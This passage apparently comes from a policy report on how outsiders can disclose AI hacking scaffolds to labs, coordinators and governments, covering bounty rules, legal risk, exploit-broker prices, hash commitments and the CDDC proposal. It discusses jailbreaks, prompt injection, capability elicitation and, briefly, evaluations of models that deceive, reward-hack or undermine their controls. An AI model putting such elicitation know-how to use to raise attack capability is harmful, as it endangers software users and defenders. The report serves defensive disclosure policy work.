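Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that the labs had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Reporting forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's. The team found little evidence that labs publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' models.

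Two gaps in the forms matter particularly for a scaffold. Most forms record only the model's name, although developers told the team that they also need its version and how the reporter accessed it. A scaffold's results can depend heavily on these settings. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the problem or is about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first. A finder should include all these details even where the form has no space for them.

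The survey is already slightly out of date. The team looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic has since closed its old HackerOne form and moved vulnerability reports to its bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws. The bounty requires testers to open accounts with an email address tied to their HackerOne profile, so anonymous reporting may now be harder.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

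A report to FLARE-AI goes through the following stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even as evidence, so in that case the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
2. The first two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30.
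3. The reporter selects the affected products. The form then shows company policies that the flaw may violate and suggests recipients.
4. The software produces a report in a format that other organisations' systems can process automatically. The reporter can download it without giving a name, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
5. If the reporter wishes, the software sends the report to any of several dozen developers, coordinators, security agencies and databases.

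Someone with an untried hacking scaffold would answer no, yes and no, and would then get questions about malicious use. At the last stage, if the report names a model, the software automatically adds the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases to the list of recipients. This saves a lot of work when many people should know about a flaw. But some of those databases are public, so a finder who wants to keep a technique private should download the report and choose the recipients by hand.

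FLARE-AI was still at the demonstration stage when Longpre and colleagues described it. Several organisations had promised to connect their systems, and security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses.

### Is a more capable model a flaw?

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Suppose a scaffold triples a model's success at breaking into practice networks on the finder's own computers. The model has worked as its maker intended, so whether the scaffold reveals a flaw depends on the policy in question.

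A lab's usage policy forbids customers to attack other people's systems. The scaffold would make such attacks easier, but so would an ordinary debugger, and if everything that helps a customer break the rules counted as a flaw, the category would have hardly any limit. A policy on what the model should refuse isn't grounds for calling the scaffold a flaw either, because a scaffold may send only requests that the lab permits.

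Such a finding fits better under the lab's own safety framework. For example, if an outsider's scaffold pushed a released model over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, the company could be unknowingly breaking its own commitments. That would be a fairly plain policy violation, but an outsider can seldom prove it without the lab's tests and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

The definition of a hazard is easier to meet. Longpre and colleagues use the word for conditions that may lead to an incident, even if no policy is violated, so a very good hacking scaffold would qualify. Their form accepts hazards as well as flaws, but recipients apply their own rules. Five of the 12 systems in the survey accept hazards, and none of the five belongs to a major lab, CERT/CC or a national government.

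### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, alongside its older one for security (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty mainly covers attacks that hijack a customer's agent, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

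A general hacking scaffold would probably meet neither requirement, because most of the people it endangers are not OpenAI's users and no single step would fix it. A scaffold that relies on one setting of OpenAI's service is more likely to qualify. So is one built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the programme also covers harmful actions by the company's agents if the finder can show plausible and material harm.

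Anthropic has more channels, but most are narrow. Its bounty rules of May 2026 cover its infrastructure and code, and exclude problems with what its models write. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a public form for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, but only for those that concern biological threats. The bounty rules also give an email address for "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns", which is the most promising route for reporting a scaffold. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address for similar reports. In both documents, the company promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but someone reporting a scaffold can't count on that.

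Anthropic's disclosure rules could also restrict what the finder does next. The bounty rules forbid revealing a vulnerability to any third party until Anthropic gives written permission, but they allow people to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations whose services have them. If Anthropic applied these rules to a scaffold, the finder could tell OpenAI that it also worked on OpenAI's models, but would need permission to tell an independent evaluator. It would be sensible to settle this before sending the method.

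Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has stricter terms. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological threats, but its non-disclosure agreement bars participants from revealing a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The agreement also lets Anthropic use submissions for purposes including model development. A scaffold that also worked as a jailbreak might qualify for a reward, but its finder would be allowing Anthropic to build the technique into its products and could lose the right to warn anyone else.

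Google's reward programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google encourages people to report these problems through other channels. Its older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* came closer to addressing capabilities. They excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools", such as finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. These rules no longer apply to AI reports because Google moved AI issues to the new programme, as it announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*.

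A reviewer could reasonably use the old test to dismiss a scaffold that only matches existing tools, and one who applied it carefully would accept a scaffold that finds flaws those tools miss. But Google's example treats finding vulnerabilities as an ability one either has or lacks, whereas a scaffold usually matters because of how much better it is at finding them. A reviewer who followed the example literally could have rejected almost any scaffold for finding flaws.

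### Coordinators, governments and evaluators

CERT/CC takes reports about any company's products and can pass them to several makers at once, which no lab's channel is set up to do. Two of its staff worked on FLARE-AI, and it has begun to handle vulnerabilities in AI systems. However, its procedures are for vulnerabilities that a maker can repair. CERT/CC would be a natural place to report software flaws found with a scaffold, and it might also advise a finder on whom else to tell about the scaffold itself. A finder can ask for that advice without including the method.

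The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are better placed to judge the scaffold itself, because they test models from several companies. Neither is among the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey. An outsider would probably have to write to a general address, describe the result, and ask for a secure way to send the remaining details. Some people have proposed a dedicated government coordinator, which would make that first contact easier.

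Independent evaluators such as METR could also try the scaffold and compare it with their own. But an evaluator may not be able to tell the finder everything it knows. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. If a lab already had the same technique, METR might have learned this in confidence.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They have agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An outsider isn't party to that agreement and would have to report to a member, which could in principle pass the report to the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of labs sharing reports with competitors, though some sharing may happen out of public view. The finder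 can ask the lab whether it will pass the report on.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

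METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." The same reasoning could apply to a very good scaffold, so METR might be able to report that one existed but not how it worked.

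OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and their access is narrower:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
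- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the scheme fell short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

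These agreements give an unaffiliated finder no obvious way to report a finding. The evaluators have set tasks, mostly concerning alignment, and Transluce's staff could hardly spend part of their six weeks on an outsider's hacking scaffold. METR's team at Anthropic is more promising because it has broader access. A finder could give the scaffold to METR, whose staff inside Anthropic might then check whether the company's own tests had used one as good. METR could decline, and its confidentiality obligations might prevent it from telling the finder what it learned. Even so, this would be one of the few ways to have an independent person check what a lab did with a report.

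### What European and American rules require

Rules on outside testing mostly concern evaluators the labs have chosen. Under the European code of practice for AI developers, signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the word. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and study its answers, which might be enough for a minor update. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model itself, which might suit a large jump in capability. They also report that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

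The code's provisions on monitoring models after release are more relevant to the finder. They list anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of suitable methods, so a signatory may choose others. Signatories also agree to take applications from independent evaluators. They promise not to sue the evaluators they accept, or cut off their access, for testing models and publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must follow certain rules, including the lab's disclosure procedure.

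That procedure may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. A dangerous scaffold could easily fall under that exception. The lab could then ask for a much longer delay, and an evaluator who refused might lose the code's protection. A finder who never applied to be an evaluator doesn't have that protection at all.

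American state laws focus on reporting incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the state's emergency services office to create a way for developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report incidents. Neither law appears to require a lab to examine a scaffold sent in by an outsider if it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

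### The finder's legal risk

Building and testing a hacking scaffold can look like preparing an attack, so an outsider may get into trouble before reporting anything. The most likely penalty is probably losing an account. Labs forbid customers to attack systems without permission and watch for signs of it. OpenAI, for example, disabled an account that it connected to the operator of the DeepSeek agent. The same monitoring could flag a researcher who is attacking practice targets.

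In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a proposal from the same year with Longpre as lead author, adds that some researchers fear for their job prospects at the labs. It also points out that the companies give explicit permission only to people in their own selective programmes.

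Those programmes can help a finder who is admitted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, lets security professionals whose identity the company has checked do more of this work with its models. OpenAI also keeps a network of outside testers, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI commissions their work. Membership therefore doesn't clearly authorise a researcher's own project.

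Criminal law is a serious concern mainly when a finder tries the scaffold on someone else's systems. Running it on one's own computers, or on exercises that their owners have opened to the public, involves no break-in. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute "good faith" security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who attacked strangers' websites to measure a scaffold could expect little protection from it.

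The 2024 proposal asked the labs to promise not to sue people who do good-faith research under clear rules, and not to suspend their accounts for it. Longpre and others repeated the call for this safe harbour in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The most concrete response came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if a third party does.

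HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The field for the AI version was blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty rules, which is weak evidence that the company had not adopted it.

In its own safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over vulnerability research, but it makes no promise about account bans, and it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against letting a company make that judgement alone and recommends that both sides turn to accepted practice if they disagree.

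Even HackerOne's version may not protect someone developing a scaffold. Although it covers probing a model's behaviour and getting around its safety measures, adopting it doesn't widen the list of things a company has agreed to let people test, and none of the three labs' bounties lists scaffolding techniques. Written permission for the particular tests is a better safeguard. A finder who can't get it can run an open-weight model on their own machines against their own targets, which leaves no lab account to suspend.

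## What would lead finders to report and recipients to act?

Even a finder who faces no legal risk needs a reason to report privately. Publishing a scaffold can bring credit and selling it can bring income, but a private report usually brings neither. Some of the people who receive reports would gain from keeping a good scaffold to themselves.

### What each choice pays

Researchers who publish get citations, and independent programmers get users and perhaps job offers. Developers can also get credit for what their scaffolds discover. When a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug that AISLE's scanner had found, he listed AISLE as the author of the fix, according to Fort. A lab that quietly repeats its safety tests with somebody's scaffold creates no public record of that person's contribution.

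A finder can also keep the scaffold private and sell the work it does. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, submitted 1,060 reports to bug bounty programmes on HackerOne over 90 days and topped the platform's American ranking, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. The ranking let XBOW advertise its system's skill without showing rivals how the system worked.

The bounties were probably a small part of the attraction. HackerOne (2026) reports $89.1 million in payouts for 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, or about $970 a report. If all of XBOW's reports had been valid and earned that average, they would have brought in about $1 million. Google pays its regular finders more. In 2025 it paid 747 researchers $17.1 million, or about $23,000 each, up from about $18,000 each in 2024, according to figures in heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in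 bug bounty program 2025*. Only $350,000 of that went through its new programme for AI flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

These programmes pay for software flaws, so the owner of a good hacking scaffold has a reason to keep it secret and continue collecting payments. Software users benefit because developers can patch the flaws the scaffold finds. But evaluators learn nothing about the scaffold, so they continue to underestimate the capabilities of the models it runs on.

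### Bounties and the market for undisclosed flaws

Some finders sell to brokers, who buy working attacks on unreported flaws and resell them to governments and private organisations without telling the software's maker. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares one broker's published prices with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organisers report every flaw to the maker. The table also includes Apple's highest bounty, announced in October 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

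| Attack | Contest prize | Maker's bounty | Offer from Crowdfense, a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete takeover of an iPhone | $250,000 | $2 million, more with bonuses | $5 million to $7 million |
| Home router | $3,000 to $25,000 | – | $50,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet business equipment | – | – | $100,000 |

TrendAI calculates that the broker pays about 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for phone attacks. However, the broker's offer is only about three times Apple's own bounty. TrendAI also runs the contest and a bounty programme that competes with brokers, so it has an interest in how people see this market. The phone attacks in the first row may not be the same.

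A broker's advertised price may also be far from what sellers receive. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists such offers separately from sales supported by documents or named sources. In one of those sales, the security company Azimuth received $900,000 for getting into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting.

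According to TrendAI, brokers pay a premium for secrecy because an attack is worth more to a spy while nobody can patch it. None of the price lists it compiled includes scaffolds, so their market price is unknown. A scaffold should be more valuable than a single attack because it would keep working after a maker patched any one flaw. But the seller could keep a copy and sell it again, and a better model might make the scaffold unnecessary within months.

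Apple's bounty suggests that a lawful buyer doesn't have to match what brokers pay. TrendAI says people who sell to its programme get an assurance that nobody will misuse their work, and some finders will accept less money for that. For most finders of scaffolds, the realistic alternatives to reporting are publishing and building a company, so a reward has to compete with those.

Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to report. Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 after a flood of AI submissions (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had complained in March of invented or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Valid reports are a burden too. HackerOne found that the backlog of valid but unresolved reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies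 were fixing critical flaws 61% faster.

A claim about a scaffold could cost more to check than a claim about a bug, because the recipient may have to run a model on dozens of tasks. A programme that paid for scaffolds would need a cheap way to reject the bad ones.

### Palisade's open competitions

A contest with automatic scoring is one such way. In March 2025 Palisade Research added tracks for AI agents to two hacking competitions run with the training company Hack The Box, and offered $7,500 in prizes. Teams submitted the hidden flag for each challenge they solved, so nobody had to read a report or trust a claim.

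The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in breaking codes and working out what a program does. The agents could do all of them on their own computers. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, was a large annual event with 62 more varied challenges and 8,129 human teams. Petrov and Volkov report these results:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans, solved of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 | Rank |
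|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade's Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

Four of the seven agents in the first event missed only one challenge, and the best finished in the top 5% of all teams. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its React&Plan agent would solve about half. That agent solved 70%, and most of the outside agents did better. Petrov and Volkov concluded that a single team's tests may be insufficient and proposed elicitation bounties, prizes for getting the best performance out of AI on a given task. They suggested that governments fund AI tracks at some of the hundreds of hacking contests held each year, and that labs use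 such contests to check their own estimates.

The first event is weak evidence that paying for elicitation produces better scaffolds. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold. Imperturbable took one person 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts for existing agents, and Palisade used ordinary Claude Code with instructions for hacking contests. All three solved 19 challenges, so the contest was too easy to rank them. CAI did far better than the others at Cyber Apocalypse, but about two-thirds of those challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do.

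The competitions also show who responds to a small prize. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI attack tools, but none accepted and most did not reply. Another start-up, the maker of CAI, and three individuals asked to join without an invitation. One of three invited researchers and one of two invited labs took part. Petrov and Volkov suspected that the nine start-ups either already had customers and didn't need public proof, or could get it elsewhere, such as from bug bounty rankings like the one XBOW topped.

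The prize was also small for the work involved. If CAI's developers had won the whole $7,500, they would have earned $15 an hour for 500 hours of work. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a bounty for test tasks and expected to pay £100 to £200 an hour for successful ones. At that rate, 500 hours would cost £50,000 to £100,000. A contest can pay much less and still attract enthusiasts and people who want publicity, but the owner of a valuable private scaffold would need a better offer.

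### Does paying for better elicitation spread it?

AISI's bounty is the closest precedent for paying a finder privately. AISI asked for test tasks and also offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved an agent's planning and coding, so that it would not underestimate the models it tested. Under this arrangement, a finder can be paid for giving the evaluator a method without anyone having to publish it.

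An open contest is more likely to spread the method. It pays people to build scaffolds that might not otherwise exist. The losers keep their scaffolds but win no prize, so they may publish or sell them. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since a dangerous scaffold can spread if just one team releases it. Others can also learn what is possible from a public ranking. Petrov and Volkov's paper includes short descriptions of several agents, although most of what it describes was already public or commonplace.

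How much this matters depends on the task. A contest on exercises that agents can nearly finish anyway adds little for an attacker, and may correct a government's estimate cheaply. Paying for the best scaffold for attacking power stations would create what the buyer fears. A buyer could lower that risk by paying for scaffolds that already exist, as AISI's offer to license them allowed, instead of starting a competition to build new ones. But once people expect to be paid for existing scaffolds, some will build new ones to sell, so this approach won't limit the risk for long.

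A seller still has the scaffold after a private sale. The buyer can ask the seller not to disclose it for a period, and the seller is more likely to agree if part of the payment comes at the end of that period.

### Proving priority without revealing the method

Some finders publish early mainly because they fear someone else will get the credit. Publishing a cryptographic hash of a description of the technique, as AISLE did for its FreeBSD flaw, can reduce that pressure. If a rival later publishes the same technique, the finder can release the original document and show that they had it first, since it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same hash.

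Anthropic used this on a large scale for vulnerabilities. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of reports and attack programs, and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) had 7,349 hashes, and the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

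The method has several weaknesses, and some are worse for scaffolds than for flaws:

- **The document may be worthless.** Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". An outsider can check a flaw once the finder releases the report, but checking a scaffold means running it, and the model it was built for may have been withdrawn by then.
- **The date needs a witness.** A hash proves that the document existed when the hash became public. The commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than that.
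- **Any change breaks the match.** AISLE warned that its write-up might still change. Scaffolds change constantly, so the finder has to keep an exact copy of every version they want to claim.
- **Someone could commit to many guesses.** A person might publish hashes of 100 speculative designs and later reveal only the one that worked. Anthropic's ledger discourages this by leaving withdrawn entries visible, but an individual can post hashes under several names.
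- **A short secret can be guessed.** If the technique is a single sentence in a prompt, others can hash likely sentences until one matches. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

An evaluator could remove much of the first weakness by running the scaffold privately and publishing the score next to the hash. Others would then know, without seeing the document, that the scaffold it describes had produced that score and that the document can't be changed later.

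Even so, a hash only postpones the credit. The finder of a software flaw can claim credit once the flaw is patched or the disclosure deadline passes. A scaffold may have no such date, and a researcher who needs publications to get a job this year can't expect much from listing a hash on a CV. Hashes probably help most when a finder already wants to wait but worries that someone else will publish first.

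### What a lab gains from a private report

A lab that receives a better scaffold learns how to improve its product. A technique that helps attackers find flaws may also help paying customers find them, and labs compete to sell agents that can do this. The lab may then use the technique in its coding agent without paying or crediting the finder. This is not always bad for safety, because a lab can monitor how people use its own service, but it also gives the technique to every customer, including those who would never have built it.

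Labs don't seem to treat ordinary scaffolds as secrets. Carlini and colleagues described in some detail the scaffold Anthropic uses to find flaws. The model ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw, separate copies of an agent examine the most promising files, and a final copy judges whether each report is real and important. Anthropic withheld the model but published the outline of the scaffold, and it encouraged defenders to design scaffolds for models already on sale. This makes sense for a company that earns money whenever somebody runs its models, but it means a finder shouldn't assume a lab will share their worry about spreading a method.

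A lab has a conflict of interest when a finder reports that a scaffold pushes its model over a danger threshold, because it may have to delay a release, add safeguards that annoy customers, or admit that its published assessment was wrong. This gives it a reason to ask for more evidence, describe the scaffold as unrealistic, or request silence while it investigates. Some of those responses will be correct, since many alarming claims are mistaken, but the finder can't easily tell whether the lab sincerely doubts the result or wants to avoid the consequences.

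Software makers faced the same temptation, and researchers' deadlines gave them a reason to act. A deadline puts less pressure on a lab that cannot fix the technique, although the lab may still want to finish its own tests before the public hears of the problem. An independent evaluator has less to lose from a bad result and a clearer reason to look into it. AISI, for example, counts new agent frameworks and elicitation methods from outsiders among its reasons to retest a model.

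### What a government might keep

Governments defend computer systems and also break into them. An agency that learns of a good hacking scaffold could warn the country's hospitals, or give the scaffold to its spies and say nothing. The United States has faced this choice over software flaws for years, and uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make it.

Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the process works roughly as follows:

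1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw say whether they want to disclose it to the maker or keep it. They consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work.
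3. If they disagree, a board with members from departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense and Justice decides, by a vote if necessary.
4. If the board decides to disclose, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The process gives agencies that care about defence a say, which they would not have if the NSA decided alone. But it has large gaps. An agency can leave out flaws obtained under a confidentiality agreement, and the public can't see how many flaws the government keeps. NotPetya showed the danger of keeping them in 2017. It spread with the help of leaked American code that used a Windows flaw the NSA had reportedly kept for about five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after it learned that somebody had stolen its tools.

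A scaffolding technique would probably fall outside the process, because the charter covers weaknesses in information systems and excludes the misuse of a product's intended features. An American agency that received a scaffold would therefore have no published procedure requiring it to consult the defenders.

The conflict between attack and defence should in one respect be milder for scaffolds than for flaws. When a maker patches a flaw, a government that could exploit it loses its way in. But a government could share a scaffold with evaluators and defenders and keep using it, because most of the flaws the scaffold might find would remain. It would lose some of its advantage as defenders learned to recognise the attacks, and more if the scaffold leaked to a rival state.

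Before reporting to a government evaluator, a finder can ask whether it will pass the method to intelligence agencies. The answer may not be binding, but it is useful to know if the evaluator refuses to give one.

### Who decides which defenders hear first

Someone who reports privately also chooses who gets protection first. Anthropic made that choice for its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which gave early access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Anthropic added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security.

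In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and said that holding the model back was much like the disclosure security researchers had long wanted. But he objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. He argued that Anthropic will overlook something because its staff and knowledge are limited, and that the mistake will harm people "who never had a say."

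Schneier was most worried about software that large technology companies don't make, such as industrial controls, medical devices and regional banks' systems. A model may be weaker on this software because its training data included little of it, but an attacker who knows the field could supply the missing knowledge. He wanted access for specialists in those fields, independent audits, and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, including false alarms.

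Anthropic argued that the abilities that make such models dangerous also make them very good at finding and fixing flaws, so defenders should have them first. Carlini and colleagues added that attackers might gain more than defenders in the short term if labs released these models carelessly. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't explain why one company should choose who gets it.

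Anthropic later addressed some of the criticism. It had first required partners to keep their discoveries confidential, which a spokesperson said the partners had asked for. US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others. Anthropic then let partners share their findings with other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* also lists regulators among the permitted recipients.

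Its ledger now also gives some of the performance figures. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. The rate for the other candidates could be lower, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious.

A regional hospital can now hear about a flaw from a partner that finds it, but only if a partner has looked at the software the hospital uses. Anthropic also still chose the partners. A lone finder with a dangerous scaffold would know even less about who needs protecting and would have no staff to find out. That is a reason to involve a coordinator or a public body in choosing the recipients, despite the risk that a government will want the scaffold for itself.

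## What would a workable disclosure procedure look like?

A lone finder would struggle to judge how dangerous a scaffold is, work out who should hear about it, and hold those people to a timetable. People who find software flaws can hand much of that work to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In June 2024 a team of researchers proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC). Dual-use capabilities pose a serious risk to security or public health but may also have good uses.

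CDDC appears to be the fullest proposal of its kind. But it was mainly a plan for labs to report what their own models could do, and several of the American institutions it relied on have since changed or lost their role.

### How CDDC would work

The team interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and research groups. Its scheme has three roles. Finders include labs, the evaluators they hire, government testers and independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably an office of the US government, receives the reports. Defenders are those who can reduce the danger, such as government agencies, labs, cloud computing companies and firms that make DNA to order. A report would go through the following steps:

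1. The finder tells the lab that made the model, and also the coordinator.
2. The coordinator works out what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is.
3. It passes serious reports to a working group of defenders. The team suggested six groups, for chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, hacking, deception and political manipulation, and AI systems that act on their own. CISA would lead the hacking group.
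4. The working group checks the finding and plans a response. If hundreds of people or more could die, the president and the National Security Council take over the coordination.
5. Agencies and companies repair what they can, prepare other defences and look for the same capability in other models.

The procedure is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears of the capability. According to the team, this works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a system that has it. When a scaffold works on an open-weight model, attackers already have the model, so the procedure works only if they don't know the method.

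The team also asked labs to set up a channel for independent researchers to report capabilities. It could be part of the form for reporting security flaws, with an option to mark that the report concerns a capability and not a jailbreak. Each lab would publish a rough threshold for what is worth reporting, state how quickly it responds, and employ people who can check the claims.

To sort reports by urgency, the team wanted a version of a system that Carnegie Mellon University created with CISA in 2019 for software flaws. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes four possible decisions:

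| Decision | What it means for a software flaw |
|---|---|
| Track | Do nothing special now, and reassess if new information appears |
| Track* | Watch more closely, and fix on the normal schedule |
| Attend | Involve supervisors, perhaps publish a notice, and fix sooner than normal |
| Act | Involve the organisation's leaders, agree a response, and fix as soon as possible |

An analyst makes the decision by assessing five things: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much essential work depends on the product, and how much the public could suffer. The team preferred this method to a single severity score because it produces a decision about what to do.

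### What the proposal leaves open

The team illustrated the scheme with two invented scenarios, and the biology one is closer to the case of an outsider building a scaffold. In it, an AI tool for biological design improves until many more of its virus designs would probably work. University researchers testing the tool before release bring out this ability by retraining it and adding a scaffold. They tell the developer, which tells the coordinator. If the developer doesn't report it, the researchers can tell the coordinator directly through a whistleblower channel.

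A working group then confirms the finding in a military laboratory. Agencies may ask the developer to check who its users are, DNA suppliers improve their screening of orders, and medical researchers use the tool to develop vaccines. Meanwhile, many more groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

In this scenario the developer still controls the tool. If people had already downloaded it, checking users' identities would achieve little, and the response would depend on screening and vaccines, which could easily take longer than a year.

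The proposal also leaves the reporting threshold vague. Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were unclear, and the team agreed. Sorting capabilities into "low", "medium" and "high" would not be enough, because one agency might take "high" to mean about 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more.

Its incentives are also mainly for companies. For example, it would protect their trade secrets from public records requests and limit what agencies could do with their information. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, but the team mentioned incentives for outside researchers only in passing. A finder who could get citations or customers by publishing would gain little from using the scheme.

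To reassure labs, the team wanted government agencies not to collect any insights into how to achieve a capability. This protection suits a lab reporting a test result, but it would cause trouble with scaffolds. With a scaffold, the discovery is how to achieve the capability, and nobody can check it without running the scaffold. The team listed scaffolding among the questions for further research and thought the coordinator might later accept reports about it.

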